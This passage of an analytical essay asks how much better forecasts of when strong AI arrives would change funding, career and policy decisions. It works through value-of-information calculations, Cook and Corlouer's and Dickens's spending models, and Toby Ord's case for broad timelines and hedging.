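Amodei argues that Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses". If a law takes five years to pass, it matters a good deal whether strong AI is three years away or ten.

But only a near date can create this kind of urgency. Evidence that strong AI will come in 2060 rather than 2080 won't make a legislator hurry. Brundage also accepted that policy might still move slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous.

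### Large budgets and slow projects

The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Brundage that the date matters a great deal to anyone with a very large budget. Some projects could absorb nearly all the money effective altruists have, and whether those projects are worth the cost depends on how likely they are to be needed. When a result is useful only if AGI arrives in the next ten years, doubling the chance of that doubles the amount worth spending on the result.

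Suppose a project costs $1 billion and would do $10 billion worth of good if strong AI arrives within ten years, but none otherwise. It is worth funding if the chance of that is above 10%. Two people who both give strong AI a 50% chance by 2100 could disagree about funding the project, because the chance within ten years is 7% on the even curve described earlier and 20% on the early curve.

Brundage asked for real examples, since most of the enormous projects he could think of were attempts to change the date itself. Shulman suggested AI research, chip production and political spending in the United States, and said that keeping a favoured AI company at the cutting edge could alone use up all the money. He added protective equipment, ways to detect new diseases, and medical countermeasures, because funders compare these with spending on AI. Brundage thought funding a company could still make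 sense on a longer timeline, for example because it might shape norms and public attitudes. But he granted that he would probably mention company funding as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post.

Shulman's second example was a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect. If someone's median year for AGI is 20 years away, AGI has a better than even chance of arriving before the technology is useful, which makes the technology less than half as important as it would otherwise be. This assumes that AGI would make the technology irrelevant, perhaps by inventing something better or by causing a catastrophe. Many slow projects would lose all their value this way, but some would keep part of it.

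The technology doesn't have to be related to AI. Brundage was mostly thinking about people who had already decided to work on AI policy, and his claim is more plausible for them than for a funder choosing between AI and something else.

### How long the work takes

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) applied this claim to alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. He estimated that, at any given time, it would take about 18 months to turn the best current idea into software, test it and deploy it. He thought it would really take less than six months, but allowed extra time because projects overrun. If AGI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should keep looking for better ideas and a better understanding of the problem, whether they have 10 years or 100.

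For decisions about training, he thought the date mattered only up to about five years. Someone with less time should recruit an experienced researcher who can contribute now. Someone with more time should look for a brilliant young person who needs three to five years of study. He accepted that the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years might greatly affect humanity's chances of survival, but he didn't think it affected these choices.

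A commenter asked what would follow if deploying an idea took five years. Wentworth answered that he would then care about the chance of AGI in roughly that time, a little about whether AGI was 10 or 100 years away, and still hardly at all about whether it was 30 or 100. So the date matters when it is close to the time a piece of work needs, and people whose work is slower than Wentworth's should set a later cutoff beyond which differences in the date don't matter.

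When Wentworth wrote this, most forecasters were very confident that AGI wouldn't arrive within 18 months. That is less true now, since nearly half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI already existed or expected it within two years. By his argument, people who expect AGI that soon have a strong reason to care about the date.

The commenter who had asked about five years also objected that some projects, such as working out what an agent is, are worth starting only if there is plenty of time. Wentworth replied that the most useful basic research solves problems that many approaches share, so each advance tends to help somebody. They agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement. If Wentworth is right, researchers rarely have to rely on a particular date when choosing projects. But if some valuable projects produce nothing until they are finished, his argument leaves out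 the cases in which the date would matter most.

The commenter jacob_cannell compared AGI with the aeroplane. When the Wright brothers were testing their early designs, the basic principles of aerodynamics had been known for decades, and it was too late to contribute much to them. If AGI is less than ten years away, he argued, most of the early theory already exists, and it is probably unwise to begin a research career that will produce nothing for five years. This limit for choosing a career is later than Wentworth's limit for choosing a project.

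### Will strong AI resemble current AI?

Daniel Paleka raised a different objection to Wentworth's argument, which is that whether AGI comes within 10 years or in 10 to 30 is closely linked to whether the first dangerous systems will look like current ones. Many researchers study the inner workings of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and their methods might fail completely on another design.

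Wentworth agreed that the design matters, but thought people should investigate it directly. In his view, the date depends on which design succeeds first, not the other way around. Adam Jermyn replied that if humanity permanently lost the ability to make chips tomorrow, AGI would take much longer, and researchers would have time to discover a more efficient design. Someone who learned only about the chips should therefore also change their mind about which design will succeed first. Wentworth was willing to accept a narrower point, that it matters how long the current design would take to succeed if nothing replaced it.

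Jermyn seems to have the better of this, though the effect can be modest. Suppose someone thinks current designs would account for 90% of the cases in which strong AI arrives within ten years and 40% of the cases in which it arrives later this century. (These percentages are invented.) If strong AI does arrive by 2100, the chance that it uses a current design is then

(6.8 × 0.9 + 43.2 × 0.4) / 50 ≈ 47% on the even curve,

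(20 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.4) / 50 = 60% on the early curve.

A researcher might reasonably choose a different project if the estimate were 60% rather than 47%. But evidence that current designs will soon stall could change the estimate by far more than those 13 points, so Wentworth's advice to study the designs directly is still good.

Zach Stein-Perlman worried that readers would turn "the date is mostly irrelevant to alignment research" into "the date is mostly irrelevant". He said that people in policy use timelines to set priorities. When Wentworth asked which decisions depended on timelines, Steven Byrnes pointed him to Shulman's comments. Wentworth considered the idea of buying up all the advanced chips, and argued that it depends on the date only if AGI is less than about five years away. Chip makers would raise their prices within months and their output within about two years. If someone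 bought the companies, new ones would enter the market in about five years. This is a reasonable answer about chips, but it doesn't address political spending, biosecurity or technologies that take 30 years.

### Near dates and distant ones

A safety researcher who commented on Brundage's post thought that the time left matters roughly on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, going from 5 years to 10 matters as much as going from 20 to 40, since both are doublings, and about three times as much as going from 20 to 25. With 5 years left, this person would scale up the best existing methods despite their flaws. With 10, they would look for new concepts, and with 20 they would spend more time clarifying the problems and mentoring others. They guessed that a quarter to a half of AI safety researchers would find better timeline forecasts useful in this way.

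Some people who publish timelines take a sharper view. They think it makes little difference whether the median year for AGI is 6 or 15 years away, but a lot of difference whether there is a 20% or a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years. Are these really so different? If the hazard rate is constant and the median is *m* years away, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

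1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*).

A median of 6 years implies a 29% chance of arrival within three years, and a median of 15 years implies a 13% chance. Chances of 50% and 20% within three years imply medians of 3 and about 9 years. If both comparisons were about the same event, the second, which is supposed to matter a lot, would involve a smaller difference in medians (about six years against nine) but nearly twice the difference in the chance of arrival within three years (30 points against 16). So near dates do deserve more attention, though 16 points isn't obviously a small difference.

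The same formula gives the chance that strong AI arrives before a piece of work is finished:

| Median year is | Work takes 18 months | Work takes 5 years | Work takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years away | 29% | 69% | 99.9% |
| 6 years away | 16% | 44% | 97% |
| 15 years away | 7% | 21% | 75% |
| 30 years away | 3% | 11% | 50% |
| 74 years away | 1% | 5% | 24% |

For work that takes 18 months, it hardly matters whether the median is 30 or 74 years away, as Wentworth thought. For work that takes 30 years, it makes almost no difference whether the median is 3 or 6 years away, because the work will almost certainly come too late, but the difference between 15 and 74 years is large. People who say that only near dates matter are usually thinking about quick projects. People who plant forests or develop new kinds of power station have more reason to care about distant dates.

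Advocates of the sharper view also think it is worth arguing hard for a very early date when the evidence supports one, for example if there is more than a 25% chance of strong AI within two years. This advice doesn't help someone who expects strong AI to come from a single sudden discovery, because they may not be that confident until it is too late. They would do better to argue that AI could be dangerous and arrive without much warning.

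### Demands that stay the same

People who campaign for a pause on developing the most capable AI have another reason to ignore changes in the forecasts. They want governments to stop this work until it is safe to continue, whether strong AI is two years away or fifteen. Some of them argue that a good plan should already allow for more powerful systems, so anyone who has to change strategy whenever a company releases a new model probably had a poor strategy.

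They also complain that people treat the median year as a deadline. Suppose someone's median for strong AI is five years away, with a constant hazard rate. One project would do 4 units of good a year from the start, and another would do nothing for three years, then 10 units a year. The two look equally good over five years, because each does 20 units. But the median implies a 50% chance that strong AI will take longer than that. If each project continues until strong AI arrives, the quick one would do about 29 units of good on average and the slow one about 48. Someone who abandons the slow project because it won't finish in time is making a mistake, even if their timeline is correct.

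This is a good argument against reacting to every revision, but it doesn't show that the plan is independent of the date. A pause gives up the benefits of new AI systems for as long as it lasts. If dangerous systems were a century away, stopping now would give up a lot of those benefits and prevent little harm for decades. Demanding a pause makes sense across a wide range of dates mainly to people who already think the danger could be fairly near.

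The best way to campaign on AI may depend on when strong AI arrives. The current US administration will be in office until January 2029. If the most important decisions come before then, campaigners need to persuade the people who hold power now, but if those decisions come later, it could be better to build support in both parties. The date also affects whether future decision-makers will remember what people are telling the public today, and whether a young campaigner has time for several years of graduate school. Foundations have to decide how much to spend now and how much to save. None of these choices requires a new forecast every month, but each depends on whether the important decisions are a few years away or much further off.

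People who work on AI governance made a broader case for this in 2022, when they compared a world in which AGI arrives before about 2030 with one in which it arrives later:

| | AGI before about 2030 | AGI later |
|---|---|---|
| Likely builders | Companies already trying | Also new companies, governments and Chinese developers |
| Best place to work | Inside the leading companies | National governments, and with researchers in China |
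| Whom to recruit | Senior researchers and very motivated young people | Students who may contribute much later |
| A vital new organisation with imperfect founders | Fund it | Wait for better ones |

They were less sure of some rows than others, and one critic thought they underestimated how much governments would want to control advanced AI even before 2030. Still, a student recruited to AI safety today may take ten years to do important work, and national laws take years to pass, so these choices depend on how much time is left. The table originally compared 5 to 10 years with 15 to 20 years. Now that 2030 is just over three years away, the first column describes a much more urgent situation than it did then.

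Nobody knows which column they are in, and small changes to a forecast don't settle it. If the hazard rate is constant, moving the median from 15 years away to 13 raises the chance of arrival within ten years only from 37% to 41%. A funder could respond by moving a little money from one column to the other, but an individual usually has to choose one career, and a four-point increase will seldom change that choice.

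### Someone at 50% by 2100

Many of these writers think the most important step is accepting that strong AI has a substantial chance of arriving this century, and someone who puts that chance at 50% has already taken it. One commenter on Brundage's post, who thought AGI would matter enormously, saw value in learning whether its chance by 2100 was 1% or at least 10%, but cared much less whether its chance by 2050 was one third or two thirds. Another commenter asked about a 50% chance by 2027 versus 50% by 2050, a difference that is harder to dismiss as unimportant.

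How much a different forecast would change this person's plans depends on what they are deciding. The even and early curves, both starting from the end of 2026, give these chances that strong AI will arrive in the period that matters:

| Decision | Period that matters | Even curve | Early curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to stop research and deploy the best current idea | 18 months | 1% | 3% |
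| Whether to lobby mainly the current US administration | 2 years | 1% | 4% |
| Whether to train a newcomer or hire an expert | 5 years | 3% | 10% |
| Whether to pay for something useful only if strong AI comes soon | 10 years | 7% | 20% |
| Whether to begin a technology that takes 30 years | 30 years | 20% | 42% |

For the first three decisions, acting as if there is time makes sense under both curves, although a large organisation might also hire a few experts because of the 10% chance within five years. Someone who has only these decisions to make would gain nothing from further debate about 2050 or 2080, because only strong evidence about the next few years would change them.

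The two curves can lead to different choices about the last two. If strong AI would make the 30-year technology useless, the technology keeps about 80% of its value on the even curve but only 58% on the early one. This difference could affect whether the technology is worth starting, especially if there is a good alternative.

The estimate for 2100 is a poor guide to these decisions. If someone with the even curve raised that estimate from 50% to 60%, their ten-year chance would rise only from 7% to 8%, and they still wouldn't fund the billion-dollar project, which requires a ten-year chance of 10%. They would fund it only if they raised their estimate for 2100 to 74%. Someone with the early curve would fund it with an estimate for 2100 of just 50%.

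## How much is a better estimate worth?

People can work out what a better estimate is worth before they have it. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. Health economists use it to decide whether to fund another study. The same calculation applies to a discussion about when strong AI will arrive, as long as someone has a choice that could depend on the answer.

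### Two plans

Someone has to choose between two plans. The slow plan could be to found a research institute that trains its own staff, and the fast plan to push existing methods into use. The payoffs, in invented units, depend on whether strong AI arrives within 20 years:

| | Within 20 years | Later | Average at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow plan | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Fast plan | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

If *p* is the chance of arrival within 20 years, the slow plan is worth 10 − 9*p* on average and the fast plan is worth 4 + *p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.6, so the fast plan is better only above 60%. Someone who puts the chance at 50% should choose the slow plan, which is then worth 5.5 on average.

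If they could find out for certain before choosing, they would learn half the time that strong AI was coming early, choose the fast plan and get 5. The other half of the time they would choose the slow plan and get 10. The average is 7.5, so perfect knowledge is worth 7.5 − 5.5, or 2.0. In general, for plans *a*, possible states of the world *s* and payoffs *u(a, s)*,

value of perfect information = E[maxₐ *u(a, s)*] − maxₐ E[*u(a, s)*],

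where E is an average weighted by the person's present credences and maxₐ picks the best plan. In the first term the person learns *s* and then chooses. In the second they have to choose first.

According to Boncompte Pons (2018), the logician Klemens Szaniawski defined this quantity in 1967 as the most a decision-maker would pay for perfect information. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to bringing medical tests to market, explains that it depends on how likely the present decision is to be wrong and how large the resulting loss would be. Here the slow plan has a 50% chance of being the wrong choice, and the loss would be 5 − 1 = 4 units, so the value is again 0.5 × 4 = 2.0.

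No discussion will reveal the date for certain, so 2.0 is only a ceiling. Most evidence just shifts the credences. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls the benefit of collecting a particular set of data the expected value of sample information. For evidence *e*, the formula is

value of evidence = E[maxₐ E[*u(a, s)* | *e*]] − maxₐ E[*u(a, s)*].

These are the results for four discussions, each equally likely to have either of two outcomes:

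| Credence afterwards | Best plan | Average payoff | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% or 55% | Slow either way | 5.5 | 0 |
| 30% or 70% | Slow at 30%, fast at 70% | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| 20% or 80% | Slow at 20%, fast at 80% | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 0% or 100% | Slow at 0%, fast at 100% | 7.5 | 2.0 |

The first discussion may be interesting and gives the person a better estimate, but they choose the slow plan whatever the result. They gain only if their estimate ends up above 60%, and each percentage point above that is worth 0.1 units.

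The discussion in the third row could be about a single fact. Someone might think that strong AI has an 80% chance of arriving within 20 years if current methods are enough and a 20% chance if they aren't, and be undecided about whether they are. Settling that point would be worth half as much as knowing whether strong AI will arrive in time. *A guide to value of information methods* calls this the value of partial perfect information, and it helps people decide what to argue about.

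Perfect knowledge is worth 4*p* below the tipping point of 60% and 6(1 − *p*) above it, so its value peaks at 2.4 for people at the tipping point. A person who gives strong AI a 50% chance by 2100 is usually well below that point, because this choice depends on the chance within the next 20 years. The even curve described earlier gives a 14% chance by 2046, which makes perfect knowledge worth about 0.5, and the early curve gives 40%, which makes it worth 1.6. Two people with these curves disagree a good deal about the next 20 years, but both should choose the slow plan.

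### Many small changes

Several small changes can together be worth something even when each alone is worth nothing. Suppose each discussion is equally likely to raise or lower the person's credence by five points. One discussion is worth nothing. Two are also worth nothing, because they can raise the credence to at most 60%, where the plans are equally good. After three, there is a 1 in 8 chance that the credence is 65%, where the fast plan is better by 0.5, so three discussions are worth about 0.06.

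Most goods have diminishing returns, but here the third discussion is worth more than the first. The economists Radner and Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that information can behave this way, and that the first small amount may be worth nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) shows that much depends on how one measures the amount. Under the measure it proposes, even the first small amount has some value in any non-trivial decision. But if the information comes in the form least useful for the decision, the first small amount is almost always worth nothing.

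In the two-plan example, a certain move from 50% to 45% or 55% is worth nothing, while a 1% chance of learning the answer outright is worth 0.02. So a person at 50% should prefer a discussion that probably won't change their estimate but might settle the question to one that is certain to change their estimate slightly.

### Setting the cost against the gain

If a discussion takes up a share *c* of the time the person would have spent on their plan, the one that ends at 30% or 70% pays as long as

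6.0 × (1 − *c*) > 5.5,

which means that *c* must be less than one twelfth. They could spend a month of every year on it, which is a lot of discussion.

But that assumes the discussion is certain to move them by 20 points, and someone who has given the same answer for 16 years can hardly count on that. By Laplace's rule, such a person has a 1 in 18 chance of a substantial revision in the next year. If a revision takes them from 50% to 30% or 70%, and they otherwise stay put, a year of discussion is worth 0.5/18, or about 0.03. It is worthwhile only if it takes less than 0.5% of their time, a little over one working day a year. That justifies an evening or two with a well-informed opponent, but not following the argument every week unless they enjoy it.

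A large foundation can afford much more, because a study costs the same however much money depends on it. Going from 5.5 to 6.0 is a gain of 9%. For a foundation about to spend $100 million, that is like having another $9 million, if the good it does is proportional to its spending. A $500,000 study would pay for itself if it had about a 6% chance of causing such a revision. The foundation could also publish the study for others to use free of charge.

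### How fast a funder should spend

Real funding decisions usually involve more than two options. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) imagine a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well. The funder can pay for safety research or for influence over how people develop AI, or invest the money and spend it later. Invested money grows, but AGI may arrive before the funder spends it. Spending everything at once is wasteful, because doubling a year's research budget raises that year's progress by only 23%.

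The funder chooses how much to spend each year so as to maximise

*U* = ∫ *p(t)* *Q(t)* e^(−*δt*) d*t*.

Here *p(t)* is the timeline, and *Q(t)* is the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at time *t*. As research and influence accumulate, *Q* rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. The last factor discounts later success by about 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe could make the work useless before then.

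These are approximately the best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money per year:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

(Cook and Corlouer also give figures for the hard case with later medians that differ from these by a few points.) So the date matters a lot in this model, especially if the problem is hard. But Cook and Corlouer estimated that people concerned about AI risk were spending at most 3% of their money a year, which is below every figure in the table. A funder who trusted the model in 2022 therefore had a reason to spend faster, even without knowing which column was right.

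The size of the benefit from spending faster is less clear. On their institute's website, Cook and Corlouer say that the best schedule is usually 15% to 50% better than continuing at about the current rate. The forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* gives 5% to 35%. Their detailed results range from under 2%, if the safety problem is hard and the median forecast for AGI is 2050, to 39%, if the problem is of medium difficulty and the median is 2030.

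### Correcting a wrong timeline

Later the same year, Cook (2022) used this model in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* to estimate what a better timeline is worth. He considers a funder who is unsure which of two timelines to believe. The short timeline has a median of 2027, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2025 and 75% by 2030. The medium timeline, taken from Metaculus, has a median of 2039, with a 25% chance by 2030 and 75% by 2060.

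A funder with credence *p* in the short timeline mixes the two in that proportion and finds the best spending schedule for the mixture, *S(p)*. After some thought, the credence becomes *p′* and the best schedule becomes *S(p′)*. Cook judges both schedules by the new credence:

gain = *U*(*S(p′)* | *p′*) / *U*(*S(p)* | *p′*) − 1.

He does this for two versions of the model. One is about money. The other is about capacity, such as skills, people and trust, which grow if a team invests in them but which it can also use up on urgent work. For a problem of medium difficulty, someone who goes from certainty in the wrong timeline to certainty in the right one improves their chance of success, after discounting, as follows:

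| Version | Correction | Old schedule | New schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Medium to short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money | Short to medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | Medium to short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity | Short to medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

Cook writes in his summary that correcting a medium timeline to a short one gains 40% and correcting a short one to a medium one gains 20%, but he seems to have swapped the two figures. In his detailed results, as in the table, people who are wrongly convinced that AGI is near gain the most from a correction, because they would otherwise spend too much too early and lose years of growth.

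The 20% gain is an increase of 3.5 percentage points in the chance of success, and it goes to a funder who was certain of the wrong timeline. A funder deciding whether to pay for a forecast doesn't know yet which timeline is right. If they think the two equally likely and follow the medium schedule, their chance of success is the average of 0.178 and 0.172, or 0.175. If they could learn which timeline was right, it would be the average of 0.213 and 0.172, or about 0.193. Perfect knowledge would therefore raise their chance of success by at most 10% in relative terms, and probably less, since a schedule designed for the mixture should do better than the medium one. The same calculation for the capacity version gives at most 6%. For a funder who is already 95% sure of the medium timeline, perfect knowledge adds at most about 1% in the money version.

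Cook finds little or no gain when a credence moves by less than 10 points, and very little even when it goes from 40% to 60%. The funder can adjust the budget slightly each time, so there is no single tipping point. But small errors near the best schedule lose little value, because the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Being wrong by 5 points loses about a quarter as much as being wrong by 10. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) gives general conditions under which the first small amount of information is worth nothing, some of which cover flexible choices like this.

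In one of Cook's comparisons, the largest gains from correcting a timeline were about as large as the gain from raising the community's spending from its actual rate to the best rate. Funders could have raised spending without any new forecast.

### Time spent thinking

Deliberation also takes time away from work. In an appendix, Cook imagines someone who thinks about timelines for *T* years and then changes their plan. They lose the work they would have done in those years, but afterwards they achieve more each year until AGI arrives. If the new plan is better by a fraction *g*, and they can expect *L* years of work between the end of their deliberation and AGI, they have no reason to regret it as long as

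*T* ≤ *gL*.

Someone with ten years left could spend up to two years thinking and still break even if the resulting plan were 20% better. If it were only 1% better, the limit would be about five weeks. The limit is longer for people who learn that they have more time than they expected, because they have more years in which to use the better plan.

This tests for regret after the person has changed their mind. People who deliberate and change nothing have lost the time, so anyone deciding beforehand whether to deliberate has to average *g* over all possible outcomes. A 1 in 10 chance of a 20% improvement gives an average of 2%, which justifies about ten weeks of deliberation if ten years are left. Cook calls the calculation highly flawed. It assumes that the person learns from existing arguments and does no new research, and that nobody can do other work in the meantime.

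### How far to trust the figures

Cook was less confident in these results than in the spending rates they build on, and he expected the gains to shrink in a version that allowed for uncertainty about the other inputs. He had chosen values for these roughly 40 inputs himself, after spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". When he later varied nearly all of them at random, the best constant spending rate came out at 4% to 6% a year.

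A reader with experience of such models thought the general approach was sound, but found mistakes he considered large enough to make the exact numbers unreliable. One mistake was that the value of spending in the last months before AGI depended on the unit used to count the money. Cook answered that the main results assume no such spending.

The timelines also date from 2022. The short one gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2025, which has passed, and its median is next year. This July, Metaculus's forecast for its more demanding question was October 2032, between Cook's two medians. A funder today would be undecided between different timelines from Cook's, so the percentages would no longer apply.

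Misjudging the available money could matter as much as misjudging the dates. The original model started with $4 billion for AI risk, an estimate that counted part of the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the next month. Halving the starting money lowers the chance of success in that model from 0.317 to 0.219, a bigger drop than either timeline error causes in the money version.

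### A model in which dates matter less

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens 2021) had already found a much weaker effect with a simpler model. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. They don't know how much research it will take to make AGI safe.

| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year for a decade, then 1–2% |
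| Around 2050 | 3% a year at its peak |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines still mean faster spending in Dickens's model, but the rate never goes above 5%. Moving the median from 2050 to a decade away raises the peak rate by about two percentage points. In Cook and Corlouer's model, moving the median from 2050 to 2030 raises the best rate by 10 to 30 points.

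Much of the difference seems to come from Dickens's assumption that donors can still put their remaining money to good use after AGI, which leads them to hold some back. William Kiely objected that a friendly AGI would be worth so much that the leftover money hardly counts, and that donors should just maximise the chance of getting one. Dickens replied that an earlier version had done this and led to much higher spending, in some cases all the remaining money at once. He changed it because donors with only one thing to spend on will obviously spend a lot on it, and he wanted to see whether shorter timelines still meant faster spending when donors had an alternative. Spending was still faster with shorter timelines, but a reader who agrees with Kiely should expect the date to matter more than it appears to in the table.

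Dickens (2026) returned to the question in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, with a model for his own donations. He assumes that his money will stop mattering once AI transforms the world, and that he would give equal amounts every year if he knew when that would be. If five years and ten years are equally likely, he splits his money evenly between the two cases. He would then give 15% of his starting wealth each year for five years, and 5% a year for the next five if AI hasn't transformed the world by then. If his median estimate were seven years away, he would give about 20% in the first year.

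The date matters far more here. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* tries two shapes of curve. With one of them, a log-normal of constant width, doubling the median halves the first donation, so a median 28 years away would mean about 5%. But much of this effect follows from Dickens's decision to spread his money evenly over the time left. He also ignored investment returns, which he puts at about 5% a year after inflation, while a commenter thought 50% to 100% was reasonable for funds that bet on AI. The philosopher Will MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* argued for 30–50%, partly because new donors' money would grow faster than investments in AI.

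Someone deciding how fast to spend may therefore learn more from discussing investment returns, or what money will be worth after strong AI, than from discussing when strong AI will arrive.

### Choices outside the models

These models all address when to spend money, so they can't estimate what a better timeline is worth to a student choosing a degree or a campaigner choosing which politicians to talk to. One commenter told Dickens that AI safety was short of people more than money, so it mattered more whether people should do the work now or recruit and train others. Dickens calculated that if investment makes the supply of labour grow by 20% a year, and the median forecast is 2050, everyone should only build capacity until then. He wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly, and people seem unlikely to follow the advice.

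The models also treat all donors as a single funder. Real donors react to each other, and each may spend less if they expect the others to spend more. Cook and Corlouer think the models' biggest weakness is how poorly they account for safety research that the funder doesn't pay for. If there is a lot of that research, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters. In the models, the funder's spending also can't change when AGI arrives, although delaying AGI is one of the main things some funders want to pay for.

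Funders also learn by waiting. One who revises the budget every year will learn in 2030 whether strong AI arrived before then, so a discussion now is valuable only for what it reveals sooner. But people discussing the date may learn something else that changes their plans, such as how hard the safety problem is, and a model that counts only changes to the timeline leaves this out.

### When another discussion pays

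More discussion is worth having when the credence is near the tipping point where the choice would change, the discussion is likely to move the credence, and it takes little effort compared with what depends on the choice. The tipping point is the best place to start, since people can often estimate it in a few minutes without settling anything about the date.

In the two-plan example, the threshold was 60%. Someone with the even curve has a credence of 14%, which has at most a 23% chance (0.14/0.6) of ever reaching 60%, whatever the evidence turns out to be. They can choose the slow plan without debating the forecast further.

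The same person is much closer to the tipping point for the earlier $1 billion project with a possible $10 billion payoff, since their credence is 7% and the project breaks even at 10%. Suppose a discussion is equally likely to move them to 2% or 12%. At 2% they still turn the project down, but at 12% they fund it and expect a net gain of $200 million. The discussion is therefore worth $100 million on average, although the same five-point change was worth nothing in the choice between the slow plan and the fast one.

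## How should an uncertain date shape a plan?

People who stop debating when strong AI will arrive still have to plan for a range of possible dates. Knowing only the chance that it arrives by 2100 barely helps them plan.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 two people both give strong AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100. One thinks the hazard rate is constant, while the other puts half of that 50% in the next ten years.

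| | Constant hazard rate | Front-loaded curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by 2036 | 9% | 25% |
| Chance of arrival by 2046 | 17% | 40% |
| Value left in a ten-year project | 91% | 75% |
| Value left in a twenty-year project | 83% | 60% |

The last two rows assume that a project does all its good if it finishes before strong AI arrives, and none otherwise. To be worth choosing over something that pays off at once, the ten-year project must be 1.1 times as good (1/0.91) with the constant hazard rate and 1.33 times as good (1/0.75) with the front-loaded curve. The twenty-year project must be 1.2 and 1.7 times as good, respectively. Someone whose favourite project is twice as good as the next best should choose it in all four cases, so they don't need to know which curve is right.

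### Planning for many dates at once

Toby Ord recommends planning for a wide range of possible dates in his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and many of them are very unsure themselves.

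Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He defines it as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because AI that reached it would probably disrupt any unfinished plan. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, with 10% of the probability on either side.

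That interval is lopsided. A constant hazard rate with the same median would give an 80% interval of about 2 to 40 years. Ord's figures imply an average hazard rate of 5.6% a year until 2038 and 1.8% a year over the following 88 years. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2038, his forecast implies that the wait will probably be long, not that the technology is overdue.

Even people with short timelines can have a very wide spread. Kokotajlo forecasts AI that can match the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. His most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides this forecast by US presidential term, and the same can be done for the two curves above, with the front-loaded curve's first 25 points spread evenly over ten years:

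| Arrival | Kokotajlo | Front-loaded curve | Constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 5% | 2% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 10% | 4% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Later or never | 24% | 75% | 91% |

The 2029 to 2033 term is the most likely in Kokotajlo's forecast, but a campaigner who planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. On the other two curves, a campaigner who planned only for arrival after 2037 would probably be right, but would be unprepared for a 9% or 25% chance of earlier arrival, which most people would take seriously in any other setting.

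Ord warns policymakers against picking whichever credible date they like best. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also think it credible that it won't. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since that will probably happen only when it is too late to do much. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he listed several errors, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. His median was still 2038, but he told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

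One person who heard an earlier version of Ord's essay as a talk found its main idea obvious, but said it may have sped up their thinking about a major life decision.

### How much to hedge

Ord uses "hedging" to mean giving the early arrival of strong AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if it happens soon. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much more.

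Suppose a group divides its budget between work that helps if strong AI arrives by 2036 and work that helps if it arrives later. Each time the group doubles its spending on either kind, it does the same amount of extra good. Early arrival has probability *p*, and the work matters *m* times as much in that case. The group should give early arrival the share *x* that maximises

*pm* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*),

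which is

*x* = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

| Work matters in the early case | Share with constant hazard rate | Share with front-loaded curve |
|---|---|---|
| As much as in the late case | 9% | 25% |
| 3 times as much | 23% | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 50% | 77% |

If the work matters equally in both cases, the group should match its spending to the probabilities. Any hedging beyond that depends on *m*, which affects the result as much as the curve does. Two people who argue about how much to spend on early arrival may therefore agree about the date but disagree about *m*.

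An individual can choose only one career, so they usually do better to pick work that suits them and that the group lacks. People already in senior jobs at AI companies or in government are well placed to act if strong AI comes soon, while a school pupil can do much more if it comes late, even if they all forecast the same date.

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge much more against early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on making AI go well have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date, though he says it is hard to know everything they are working on.

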